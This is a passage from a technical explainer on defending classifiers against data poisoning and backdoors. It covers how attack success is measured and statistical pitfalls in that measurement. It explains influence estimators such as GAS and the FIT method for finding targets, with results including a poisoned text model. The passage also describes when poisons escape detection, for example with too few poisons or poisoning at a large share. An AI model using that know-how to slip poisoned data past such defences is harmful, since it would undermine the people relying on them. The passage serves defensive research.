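The third car that Xu and colleagues show had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.61%. Its EPA was 0.0275, meaning that clean models labelled it correctly in fewer than 3% of the checks. If those models usually called it a truck, an attack aiming for "truck" could count as a success without any poisoning.

Before comparing adversarial labels, Xu and colleagues therefore removed every combination of image and adversarial label in which the clean model already gave that label, which was 1,135 of 9,000, or 12.6%. A single clean model gives each of their 1,000 images one label and so could rule out at most 1,000 combinations, which suggests that they checked several models. Leaving these cases in would inflate the ASR. If an attack works on 70% of the other combinations, counting the 12.6% as successes raises its ASR to 74%. It would also make a defence look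 worse, since removing poisons cannot correct errors that the poisons did not cause.

The transfer-learning experiments used a stricter screen, keeping only images that all the clean models classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope still succeeded less often on high-EPA images (50%) than on low-EPA ones (95%), as did feature collision (1% and 28%). This is better evidence for EPA than the contrast between planes, because existing errors cannot explain it.

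Backdoor tests have a similar problem. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) uses the most common definition of success, the share of triggered inputs that receive the adversarial label, but acknowledges that it "grossly over approximates" the true rate. The definition includes inputs that already belong to the adversarial class and doesn't account for how often a clean model would assign that label by mistake. In CIFAR-10, a tenth of the test images belong to each class, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. Han and colleagues avoid the first problem by excluding the adversarial class, which is why they count over 9,000 images instead of 10,000.

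### How many trials are enough

Every trial from scratch requires training a network, so researchers run few of them. Han and colleagues used 20 per setting, and after their defence bullseye polytope succeeded in none on CIFAR-10. An ASR of 0% in 20 trials does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% or more is the one-sided 95% upper bound, for which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the formula:

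(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The attack could therefore still work up to about 14% of the time. One success in 20 raises the bound to about 22%, so a defence with a measured ASR of 0% is hardly distinguishable from one with 5%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 trials without a success, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

Whether 20 trials are enough depends on how often the attack succeeds without the defence. Bullseye polytope succeeded in at least 19 of 20 undefended trials, so a fall to none is far too large to be luck. Feature collision, at the smallest pixel limit, succeeded in only 3 of 20. If a defence had no effect and three of the 40 trials succeeded, 20 with the defence and 20 without, all three would be among the undefended trials about 12% of the time. Han and colleagues say that readers should judge the feature collision results against the low starting rate.

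The usual standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when the observed rate is zero, so it gives no useful error bar in that case. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this by setting p = 1/2 in the formula whenever they see fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. No success in 100 trials then becomes 0% ± 5 points, which is cautious but crude, since the exact upper bound is 3%. When training from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, they ran only 25 trials per attack, and bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of them and gradient matching in 32%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the results do not show which attack is stronger.

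Retraining on the same target adds less information than testing a new one. Geiping and colleagues usually test ten targets and retrain eight times for each, but the eight results for one target tend to agree, so they average within each target and compute the standard error from the ten averages. In one experiment, the ASR was 32.5% with a standard error of 12.3 points. Treating all 80 results as independent would have given a standard error of 5.2 points, which is too small. *Position* (2025), a paper about testing language models, warns against the usual normal-approximation intervals for small or correlated samples and recommends exact or Bayesian ones.

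The same problem is easy to miss with backdoors, because 9,000 test images measure the ASR of one trained model with a standard error of only about half a point. But when Han and colleagues applied SPECTRE, an earlier defence, to one backdoor in ten runs, the remaining ASR averaged 56% with a standard deviation of 7.6 points between runs. Estimating that average more precisely would require more runs rather than more test images.

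### What a report of a defence should contain

An evaluation should report the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the defence, measured on the same targets and seeds. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, finds that many papers omit the ASR without the defence, and that many choose low poisoning rates arbitrarily, which favours the defence. The evaluation should also report how often models trained on clean data already give each target the adversarial label, and either exclude the targets where this happens or count them separately.

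The report should say how the experimenters chose the targets and list the result for each one, so that readers can see whether the failures are concentrated on the easy targets. It should give the number of targets and the number of retrainings per target separately, with an interval suited to small counts. It should also state the network, the training procedure, the pixel limit, what the attacker knew, and both the number of poisons and the size of the training set, since these details strongly affected results in the benchmark.

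ASR must also be reported with the number of examples removed and the accuracy afterwards. *SoK* found that many defences reduce accuracy even when there is no attack, which is a reason to repeat the test on unpoisoned data.

Evaluating target-driven sanitization also requires training several more models on the sanitized data with new seeds, because the stopping rule guarantees zero ASR on the examined target only for the model that the defender has just retrained. If enough poisons remain for the attack to work in 30% of training runs, a single retrained model would still pass the check 70% of the time. The chance that five more models all pass is about 17%.

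## Scoring which training examples caused a prediction

Once somebody notices that the classifier labels the bird "dog", the defender wants to know which training photographs caused that label. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, treat this as a counterfactual question: how would the prediction change if the model had never been trained on a particular example? The defender could find out by retraining without that photograph. But the bird classifier trains for 30 epochs on 25,000 photographs, so testing every photograph this way would take 750,000 epochs. The result also depends on the random seed, so the defender would need several runs per photograph.

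Even knowing the exact effect of removing each training example would help little against this attack, since removing only one of the 50 poisons may change nothing. The defender would have to measure the effect of removing whole groups, and there are far too many possible groups of 50 to retrain without each one.

Influence estimators avoid retraining by calculating a score for every training example. In the formulas below, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training example i, computed with that example's own label. g_target is the gradient of the loss on the target, computed with the label the model gave it (here, "dog"), so the defender doesn't need to know the correct label.

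### Scores from the finished model

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks. The idea is to give one example slightly more or less weight in the training loss and calculate how the best parameters would shift. Removing an example from a set of n means lowering its weight from 1/n to zero, which gives

influence of i = (1/n) × g_target · (H⁻¹ gᵢ)

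The dot is the dot product. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the average training loss changes as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The score estimates how much the target's loss under the label "dog" would rise if example i were removed from training, so a large positive score means the example supports the wrong label.

Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as measuring how strongly the other training examples resist a change in the parameters. In a model with one parameter and 1,000 examples, if g_target is 2, gᵢ is 3 and H is 0.5, the influence is 2 × 3 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.012. If H is 5 instead, the resistance is ten times as strong and the influence falls to 0.0012.

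The derivation assumes that training has minimized the training loss and that this loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. These assumptions suit simple models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 highest-scoring training images in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the real ones. Deep networks break both assumptions. Koh and Liang argue that the scores can still be informative for these networks, but Hammoudeh and Lowd had to tune two extra settings to stop the calculation from diverging.

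The Hessian is also very large. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and g_target once for each target. They then take the dot product of the result with every training gradient.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, simplify the problem by looking only at the last layer. That layer computes a score for each label by multiplying the features of the input by a set of weights. Yeh and colleagues prove that each score is a sum with one term per training example, which they call its representer value:

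contribution of i to the target's "dog" score = −(1 / 2λn) × dᵢ × (fᵢ · f_target)

Here fᵢ and f_target are the features of the two pictures, and dᵢ is the rate at which example i's loss rises as its own "dog" score rises. λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training programs add to the loss.

In the proof, the gradients of the average loss and the penalty cancel out once training has converged, so the weights equal the average loss gradient multiplied by −1/(2λ). This average is a sum over training examples, so the weights and every score computed from them are also sums with one term per example.

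For a picture labelled "dog", dᵢ is the probability of "dog" minus 1, which is negative, so the picture raises the "dog" score of any target with similar features. For a picture labelled "bird", dᵢ is the probability of "dog", which is positive, so the picture lowers that score. The calculation is fast, and the whole procedure took Yeh and colleagues less than a minute for a pretrained network on CIFAR-10. But it treats the features as fixed, so it cannot detect how a poison changed the earlier layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd also write the formula with the derivative for each example's own label instead of "dog". In that form, a clean bird that resembles the target gets a positive score too, which may be one reason representer points did badly in their tests.

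### Scores from the course of training

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, which tracks the target's loss through training. If training used one example per step, any change in the target's loss during a step would be due to that step's example. The defender could add up the changes for each example, and the totals would together equal the whole change in the target's loss over training.

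Real training programs use batches, since one example at a time would be far too slow. The bird classifier uses batches of 256, and the change in loss over a step cannot show which of the 256 photographs helped and which worked against them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, therefore call the one-example assumption unrealistic. Garima and colleagues divide up the change with gradients. A step of size η against gᵢ lowers the target's loss by about η × (gᵢ · g_target), the same approximation that explains gradient-matching attacks. Summing over training gives

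TracIn influence of i = sum, over the steps t whose batch contained i, of (ηₜ / b) × (gᵢ · g_target)

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, b is the batch size, and both gradients use the parameters just before the step. Nothing in the formula requires a convex loss or a Hessian.

Saving the parameters at every step would take too much storage, so Garima and colleagues also give a checkpoint version, TracInCP. The training program saves the parameters at a few chosen steps, called checkpoints, and the defender calculates the gradients of all training examples at each one:

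TracInCP influence of i = sum, over the saved checkpoints t, of (ηₜ / b) × (gᵢ · g_target)

This formula includes examples that were not in the batch at that step, so it no longer describes what happened in the training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists relying on selected checkpoints as a possible source of error. TracInCP still found poisons better than TracIn in all of Hammoudeh and Lowd's main tests.

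They explain this with two identical copies of one training example, which should have the same influence on average. TracIn can give the copies very different scores if one was in an early batch and the other in a late one. In one of their experiments, the median loss on the poisons varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single epoch, so batch order greatly affected the scores. TracInCP compares all examples at the same points in training, so its scores are closer to an average over many possible batch orders. An attacker who doesn't know the random seed also has to design the poisons for that average.

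### Why well-learned poisons score near zero

All of these estimators give low scores to examples that the network has learned well. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. The chain rule of calculus shows where it comes from:

gradient of the loss = (slope of the loss with respect to the network's output) × (gradient of the output with respect to the parameters)

When a network gives the correct label probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's score is p − 1. A dog picture with p = 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 and a slope of −0.9. At p = 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the slope is −0.01, so the gradient is about 90 times shorter if the other factor stays the same. Representer values contain the slope directly, and the other estimators contain it through gᵢ.

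Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for a model with a single output a, a lower loss always means a smaller slope. The loss ℓ must be twice differentiable and strictly convex. It must also either fall steadily as a rises or be even, meaning symmetrical around zero. Then

if ℓ(a₁) < ℓ(a₂), then |slope at a₁| < |slope at a₂|

For a falling loss, a lower loss means a larger output, so a₁ is to the right of a₂. The slope of a strictly convex curve increases from left to right, so it is greater at a₁ than at a₂. Neither slope can be positive on a falling curve, so the slope at a₁ is closer to zero. An even loss falls on the left of zero, so the same proof applies there, and symmetry extends it to the right.

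The theorem covers the usual loss for two-class problems and squared error. With more labels, the rule holds only approximately. Suppose a network with five labels gives a dog picture a probability of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "bird". The loss is 0.69, and the gradient with respect to the five scores has length 0.71. If the network instead gives "dog" 0.45 and spreads the rest evenly over the other four labels, the loss rises to 0.80 but the gradient's length falls to 0.61. The theorem also covers only the gradient with respect to the output, not the other factor in the chain rule. However, when Hammoudeh and Lowd tracked losses and full gradients during training, the gradients' lengths closely followed the losses.

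This matters for poisons because networks often fit them early and with high confidence. An invented case shows the effect on a ranking. Suppose the target's gradient has length 1. An unusual clean photograph that the network fits badly has a gradient of length 10, and its cosine similarity to the target's gradient is only 0.1. A well-learned poison has a gradient of length 0.01 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The dot products are

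clean photograph: 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1
poison: 0.01 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.009

The clean photograph's score is 111 times the poison's, although its gradient is only weakly aligned with the target's. If the defender first scales every gradient to length one, the photograph scores 0.1 and the poison scores 0.9, so the poison ranks higher.

### Renormalized influence and GAS

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this scaling renormalization. It replaces each gradient g in an estimator with g divided by its length. For representer points, where the slope is a single number, it keeps only the sign of the slope. They call the renormalized form of TracInCP gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

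GAS(i, target) = sum, over the saved checkpoints t, of (ηₜ / b) × (gᵢ · g_target) / (length of gᵢ × length of g_target)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, so GAS is a sum of cosine similarities weighted by the learning rate. The batch size is the same for every example and does not affect the ranking. In practice the defender works through these steps:

1. During training, save the parameters and the learning rate at evenly spaced points. For the bird classifier Hammoudeh and Lowd saved five checkpoints per epoch, or 150 in all.
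2. Load a checkpoint, calculate the bird's gradient under the label "dog", and divide it by its length.
3. Calculate the gradient of each training photograph under its own label, divide it by its length, and take the dot product with the bird's scaled gradient. Multiply the result by ηₜ / b and add it to that photograph's total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other checkpoints, then sort the photographs by their totals.

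Scaling the target's gradient doesn't change a ranking based on one checkpoint, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. It matters when the defender adds up scores from many checkpoints, because the target's gradient tends to be large early in training and whenever the network's current label for the target differs from the final one. Without scaling, a few such checkpoints could dominate the total.

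Using many checkpoints also makes it less important to choose the right one. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the initial parameters alone identified the poisons better than the final ones in the bird attack, but the final parameters were better for text poisoning and image backdoors. In each of these attacks, the sum over all checkpoints beat both on average, possibly because different poisons align with the target at different times.

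Renormalization discards the length of each example's gradient, even though an example with a longer gradient moves the model further. Koh and Liang tested almost the same change by dropping the loss factor from the influence formula for a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. The changed formula overestimated the influence of many training images whose true influence was close to zero. A renormalized score is therefore a poor estimate of what removing one example would do. This is acceptable for sanitization because the defender only needs an order in which to remove examples, and the poisons matter as a group.

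*Relative influence* (RelatIF), an earlier method by Barshan and others, also reduces the scores of examples with high loss. It divides an influence-function score by the length of H⁻¹gᵢ, which estimates how far example i moves the parameters, whereas renormalization divides by the length of gᵢ. RelatIF therefore needs a separate Hessian calculation for every training example. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, one such calculation can take hours, so Barshan and others tested RelatIF on only a few hundred examples. The method applies only to influence functions and does not scale the target's gradient.

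### A test with handwritten zeros

Hammoudeh and Lowd first tried renormalization on a task they had made unrealistically easy. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes in 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and added 150 images of handwritten zeros from the MNIST dataset, labeled "airplane". These zeros served as the poisons. The target in each trial was another handwritten zero, from the test set.

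The experiment used photographs of frogs and airplanes because networks trained only on those photographs split handwritten digits almost evenly between the two labels. Once the training set included the 150 zeros, the networks labelled every test zero "airplane". The clean photographs are unlikely to have caused that change, so a good estimator should rank the 150 zeros at the top.

The rankings were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). At each position in a ranked list, precision is the share of examples up to that point that are poisons, and recall is the share of all poisons found by that point. The AUPRC is 1 if every poison ranks above every clean example. A random ranking scores about the share of poisons in the data, which is 0.015 here. If 44 of 50 poisons are at the very top of the list and the other six are far down, the AUPRC is about 0.88.

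Hammoudeh (2023), in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, gives the average AUPRC over 30 trials, each with a newly trained network and a random target:

| Estimator | Original | Renormalized |
|---|---|---|
| Representer points | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| TracIn | 0.140 | 0.617 |
| TracInCP | 0.309 | 0.977 (GAS) |

The original estimators mostly failed, even though handwritten zeros look nothing like frogs or airplanes. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although frogs carry the opposite label. Differences in loss explain much of the failure, since the networks' loss on the zeros was generally several orders of magnitude smaller than on the photographs. Renormalization improved representer points the most, by a factor of about 25. Influence functions remained poor at 0.215, so the penalty on low-loss examples cannot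 be their only problem.

Dividing by the whole gradient's length does not always work best. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried dividing only by the slope of the loss, which corrects just the low-loss penalty, and this raised the AUPRC on the zeros to 0.998. But GAS worked better on text poisoning. They attribute this to the size of the text model, in which the other factor in the gradient can vary widely between examples.

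### Scaling each layer separately

A few layers can also dominate the gradient's length. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the target's gradient in a nine-layer image network under two backdoor attacks. The first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half of the gradient's length, and the trigger determined which of the two contributed more. If a poisoned example resembles the target mainly in the middle layers, the first and last layers can obscure the resemblance.

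A version called GAS-L therefore divides the gradient into one part per layer and scales each part to length one. Its score at each checkpoint is the sum of the layers' cosine similarities. Suppose a poison's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the target's in the last layer and 0.9 in a middle layer, and the last layer's part is ten times as long as the middle layer's in both gradients. Over these two layers, GAS gives the poison (100 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 101, or about 0.11, while GAS-L gives it 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 out of a possible 2. The drawback is that a layer with little relevant information counts as much as any other.

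### Results on four attacks

The main test used four published attacks, and Hammoudeh and Lowd told each estimator which input was the target:

- The speech backdoor has 21 to 28 poisons for each pair of digits among about 3,000 recordings.
- The image backdoor has 150 poisons among 10,000 photographs in two classes. The trigger is one changed pixel, four changed pixels or faint noise over the whole picture.
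- The text attack is Wallace and colleagues' method, again with 50 poisons, but here the target is a single short review, such as "a giggle a minute".
- The image poisoning attack is the convex polytope attack from the bird experiment. The test covers birds and dogs as well as frogs and deer.

These are the average AUPRC values:

| Attack | GAS | GAS-L | TracInCP | TracIn | Influence functions | Representer points |
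|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.643 | 0.467 | 0.700 | 0.087 |
| Image backdoor | 0.915 | 0.946 | 0.519 | 0.282 | 0.091 | 0.027 |
| Text poisoning | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.316 | 0.120 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Image poisoning | 0.898 | 0.848 | 0.523 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.025 |

The scores for the text attack are averages over four target reviews. Over all eight reviews that Hammoudeh and Lowd attacked, GAS averaged 0.998 and TracInCP 0.200. A random ranking would score about 0.0007, so influence functions did better than chance but too poorly to be useful in practice.

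For birds mislabelled as dogs, GAS scored 0.892 and GAS-L 0.825. These GAS scores had a standard deviation of 0.137 between trials. Deep k-NN, a defence that other researchers designed for this kind of attack, scored 0.078 when Hammoudeh and Lowd turned its output into a ranking. GAS's lowest average in any setting was 0.738, for airplanes with a one-pixel trigger that the network labelled as birds.

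Methods that follow the whole of training do not always beat those that use the finished model. On the speech attack, influence functions beat both TracIn and TracInCP. Renormalization improved results more consistently. It also raised the scores of influence functions and representer points on all four attacks, generally by about a factor of ten. These results cover only successful attacks, which suits a defender who starts from a wrong prediction.

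### Scores for single examples and effects of groups

GAS scores each example separately, but the poisons have a combined effect on the network. Because they all train it to do the same thing, learning from some of them also lowers its loss on the others, which leaves each poison with a small gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a group effect and give it as the main reason for renormalizing.

If this is right, adding poisons should make them harder to find with a score that depends on loss. TracInCP's results roughly fit this prediction. Its average AUPRC fell from 0.495 to 0.238 as the number of image poisons rose from 50 to 400, and from 0.769 to 0.643 as the number of speech poisons rose from 10 to 30. It also fell for text poisoning, although those results varied a lot between trials. It showed no clear trend for the image backdoor. GAS's average AUPRC stayed above 0.78 in all these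 comparisons.

Ordinary influence functions assume that removing training examples shifts the model's parameters only slightly, but removing a large group can shift them a lot. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order correction, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects of removing groups from linear models. Hammoudeh and Lowd decided against using this correction for deep networks because it is slower and less stable than ordinary influence functions.

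GAS finds the poisons because their gradients tend to point in the same direction as the target's, so each one gets a high score even if removing it alone would change nothing. It does not calculate how the poisons interact, so it could miss a group whose members have quite different gradients that add up to the target's, as a gradient-matching attack might produce. None of the four attacks in the main test uses gradient matching.

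Another experiment tested whether the scores identify influential groups of training examples when none are poisoned. Hammoudeh and Lowd took a network pretrained on eight CIFAR-10 classes, fine-tuned it on the other two, and chose a test photograph that it sometimes got wrong. They ranked the training photographs by their influence on that prediction, removed a chosen percentage from the top, and trained 20 new models on the rest. If the ranking was good, these models would get the test photograph wrong more often, because they had lost the examples that supported the usual answer. The results are averages over five pairs of classes, with 30 trials each.

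Unlike the AUPRC tests, this experiment retrains the network to check whether removing the top-ranked photographs changes its predictions. Removing them caused more errors than removing random photographs for every estimator except representer points, which caused fewer. The renormalized scores did at least as well on average as the originals at every removal percentage. GAS-L was generally the best, although GAS was slightly better when a large share of the data was removed. Renormalized influence functions matched GAS when up to about 5% of the photographs were removed, but stopped improving at around 10%. The test photographs were already difficult for the network to classify, so the experiment provides less information about predictions that rest on strong evidence.

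### Storage and computation

To use GAS, the defender must have saved checkpoints during training. The text model has 125 million parameters, so each checkpoint takes about half a gigabyte at four bytes per parameter. Hammoudeh and Lowd saved three checkpoints in each of four epochs, about 6 gigabytes in total. The scores need only one number per training example, since the program can discard each gradient after using it. HyDRA, a related method, needs memory proportional to the number of training examples times the number of parameters, which for the text model would be more than eight trillion numbers.

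Computation is the larger burden, because scoring one target requires the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint. For the bird classifier, that means 150 passes through the data, compared with 30 for training. Retraining once without each photograph would take 5,000 times as many passes as scoring. Renormalization adds almost no overhead to TracInCP.

Hammoudeh and Lowd timed these methods on one Nvidia Tesla K80, a graphics processor that was already old in 2022. For one target in the image poisoning attack, GAS took about 6.7 hours, influence functions 4.3 hours, TracIn 1.6 hours and representer points 3 minutes. GAS took 7.7 hours for one target in the text attack.

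A defender examining many inputs can share most of this work among them, because the training gradients are the same for every target. The program calculates each training gradient once and compares it with all the targets' gradients, which it keeps in the processor's memory. With 135 inputs at a time, the average time for image poisoning fell to 35 minutes per input. The text model was much larger, so only five targets' gradients fit in memory, and each input still took about 2.5 hours.

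## Finding the target when nobody has reported it

When a customer complains that their emails land in the spam folder, the defender has a target to investigate. But many wrong predictions go unreported. If a poisoned face-recognition system lets the wrong person through a door, that person has a reason not to report it. The defender can still list inputs worth protecting, such as emails from important senders or photographs of people barred from the building. Any of these inputs could be a target, and the defender may not know their correct labels.

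Hammoudeh and Lowd designed FIT (framework for identifying targets) to find the target when nobody has reported it. FIT calculates how strongly every training example influenced the model's prediction for each candidate target, then ranks the candidates by how far the strongest influences stand out from the rest. In 2022 they knew of no earlier defence that identified targets. The closest work only tested whether a model contained a backdoor.

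### From influence scores to a ranking

The defender first calculates every training example's GAS score for each candidate, using the label the model gave that candidate. For the bird classifier, that means 25,000 scores per candidate. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the scores for an ordinary candidate roughly follow a normal distribution. For a target, the poisons' scores form a separate bump at the high end.

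The scores for one candidate may be more spread out than those for another, so FIT puts them on a common scale:

anomaly score of i = (GAS(i, candidate) − median of the candidate's scores) / Q

Q measures spread. The defender then chooses a whole number κ (kappa) and takes the κ-th largest anomaly score as the candidate's tail heaviness. The candidate with the heaviest tail is the most likely target.

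The usual way to standardize scores is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. This works badly here because a single extreme value can shift both by any amount. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, therefore give both a breakdown value of 0%, whereas the median holds up even when almost 50% of the data are outliers. The poisons are outliers, so the more influence they have, the more they inflate the standard deviation that divides their scores.

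The size of this effect depends on the poisons' share of the scores. Suppose the poisons score ten standard deviations above the clean examples. If they make up 1% of the scores, the standard deviation grows by about 41%, and if they make up 8%, it nearly triples. A share of 8% is realistic for the speech backdoor, where 21 to 28 poisons share a label with about 300 clean recordings.

The best-known robust measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the scores from their median. It remains reliable even when almost 50% of the scores are outliers. NIST's *qn scale*, a reference page from the US standards institute, lists two weaknesses. The MAD estimates the spread of normally distributed data imprecisely, and it assumes that the data are symmetric because it measures distances from a central value. Poisons make the scores asymmetric because they appear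 only at the high end.

Q, which Rousseeuw and Croux proposed in 1993, uses the distances between pairs of scores and needs no centre. For n scores,

Q = 2.22 × the r-th smallest distance between two scores,
where r = h(h − 1)/2 and h = n/2, rounded down, plus 1

This picks the distance about a quarter of the way up the sorted list of pairwise distances. The factor 2.22 makes Q match the standard deviation when the data are normal. *Exact Online $Q_n$ Estimation* (Nunkesser, 2026) reports an efficiency on normal data of 82.3% for Q and 36.7% for the MAD, so the MAD needs more than twice as many scores to be equally precise. That probably matters little for the bird classifier, because with 5,000 scores the typical error of either measure is below 2%. The better reason to choose Q is that the scores are lopsided. Q is also quick to calculate, because a known algorithm finds it without listing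 all of the roughly 312 million pairs among 25,000 scores.

Hammoudeh and Lowd report that FIT generally works better when the defender calculates the median and Q only from training examples that carry the candidate's predicted label, and ranks the candidate only against other candidates with the same predicted label. Their reason is that each class has its own distribution of influence. If the model labels a bird "dog", for example, dog photographs will tend to score higher than frogs or airplanes, because training on almost any dog photograph makes the answer "dog" more likely. Many clean dog photographs could therefore look unusual when compared with all five classes. The poisons normally carry the adversarial label, so they stay in the restricted comparison.

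### An example with nine scores

Suppose that only nine training examples carry the label "dog", and that the model labels two candidates "dog". One is the attacked bird, and two of the nine examples are its poisons. The other is an ordinary photograph of a dog that happens to have a near-copy in the training set. These are their GAS scores, multiplied by a convenient factor:

attacked bird: −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 12, 13
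ordinary dog: −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 20

With n = 9, h is 5 and r is 10, so Q depends on the tenth smallest of the 36 distances between scores. For the bird, seven pairs are 1 apart and the next five are 2 apart, so the tenth smallest distance is 2 and Q is 4.44. The dog has the same Q. The medians are 1 for the bird and 0 for the dog, which gives these anomaly scores:

| Candidate | Largest | Second largest | Third largest |
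|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked bird | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary dog | 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

With κ = 1, the ordinary dog ranks first because of its single near-copy. With κ = 2, the bird ranks first, since it has two strong influences and the dog has only one. With κ = 3, the candidates tie, because the bird's third-largest score comes from a clean photograph. So κ must be larger than the number of strong influences an ordinary input might have, but no larger than the number of poisons.

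The mean and standard deviation work poorly on the same scores. They would give the bird a second-largest score of 1.58. If the two poisons had ten times as much influence, scoring 120 and 130, the bird's score would rise only to 1.67, whereas the score based on the median and Q would rise from 2.5 to 26.8.

### How well the ranking finds targets

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FIT on the four attacks they had used to test the influence scores. They mixed the targets with other test inputs, ranked them, and measured the AUPRC of the ranking, counting targets instead of poisons. For comparison, they also ranked the inputs in four simple ways that do not use influence. Two rankings used the distance to nearby training examples in feature space, one starting with the most isolated inputs and the other with the least isolated. The other two used the model's loss on its own prediction, one starting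 with the most certain predictions and the other with the least certain.

The table gives averages over the settings of each attack, such as different pairs of classes. The last column shows whichever simple ranking had the highest average.

| Attack | Targets | Other candidates | FIT with GAS | FIT with GAS-L | Best simple ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 10 | 220 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
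| Image backdoor | 35 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Text poisoning | 1 | 125 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Image poisoning | 1 | 450 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

FIT was close to perfect on the first three attacks. For six of the eight film reviews, FIT with GAS put the target first in every trial. Its lowest score on a backdoor attack was 0.78, for airplanes with faint noise as the trigger. GAS-L scored 0.98 on the same attack.

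Ranking by isolation in feature space nearly matched FIT on some image backdoors. It scored 0.996 for cars with a one-pixel trigger but only 0.30 for airplanes with the noise trigger, so a defender who does not know the attack could not rely on it.

Image poisoning is the hardest test, with one target among 451 candidates. GAS had an average AUPRC of 0.83 for birds labelled as dogs, 0.90 for dogs labelled as birds, 0.86 for frogs labelled as deer and 0.72 for deer labelled as frogs. Three of the four simple rankings scored below 0.02 on every pair. The fourth, which started with the least isolated candidates, reached 0.37 on frogs. However, the opposite ranking scored similarly in Hammoudeh and Lowd's other experiments on this attack, so it is unclear which direction works.

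When there is only one target, the AUPRC equals 1 divided by the target's rank. Hammoudeh and Lowd convert an average AUPRC above 0.8 into an average rank better than 1.25, which is too favourable. If the target came first in four trials and 100th in a fifth, the average AUPRC would be 0.80, but the average rank would be about 21.

The averages put bounds on how often the target came first. A target in first place scores 1, and any other target scores at most 0.5. An average of 0.83 therefore means the attacked bird came first in between 66% and 83% of trials. For deer, the range is 45% to 72%. A defender who examined only the top candidate would miss a substantial share of these attacks, so it makes sense to check several.

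GAS-L did much worse than GAS on image poisoning, with averages from 0.33 for birds to 0.62 for frogs. This is surprising because the two were close when the target was known. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute FIT's weaker results on this attack to slightly poorer identification of the poisons, but that hardly explains so large a gap. Finding an unknown target is harder because the poisons must stand out from the clean examples and the target's tail must also be heavier than those of 450 other candidates. GAS-L may produce a few very high scores for more of the ordinary photographs than GAS does. Plain GAS is the safer choice for a defender who does not know which attack to expect.

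### What the ranking can miss

An attack with fewer than κ poisons is much harder to detect, as the tie at κ = 3 showed, but a real defender has to choose κ without knowing which attack they face or how many poisons there are. Hammoudeh and Lowd used both pieces of information. They set κ = 10 for three of the attacks and κ = 2 for image poisoning, and they lowered κ when they varied the number of speech poisons, because some training sets contained as few as six.

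The exact value of κ often matters little as long as there are enough poisons. For text poisoning with 50 poisons, changing κ from 1 to 25 shifted the AUPRC by 2.1% with GAS and 0.2% with GAS-L. Image poisoning was more sensitive. In a separate series of trials with 50 poisons, raising κ from 2 to 10 left GAS almost unchanged (0.76 and 0.75) but cut GAS-L from 0.40 to 0.19. With 200 poisons, the same change improved GAS from 0.72 to 0.88.

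A very large attack can also escape detection, because the poisons are then too common to count as outliers. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of poisoning 10% of the training data, which for the bird classifier would mean 2,500 altered photographs. If all of them were dogs, they would make up half of the 5,000 examples labeled dog, which is as many as the median and Q can withstand. An attacker with that much control over the data would be hard to stop by any method.

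FIT can find a target only if the defender includes it among the candidates. Hammoudeh and Lowd always included the target, so they did not test how likely a defender is to include it. The vulnerability measures of Xu and colleagues could help the defender choose candidates, but an attacker may need a particular target even if it is hard to attack. A list of clean inputs contains no backdoor targets, so the defender would have to include inputs that the model received in use and hope that the attacker had already tried the trigger.

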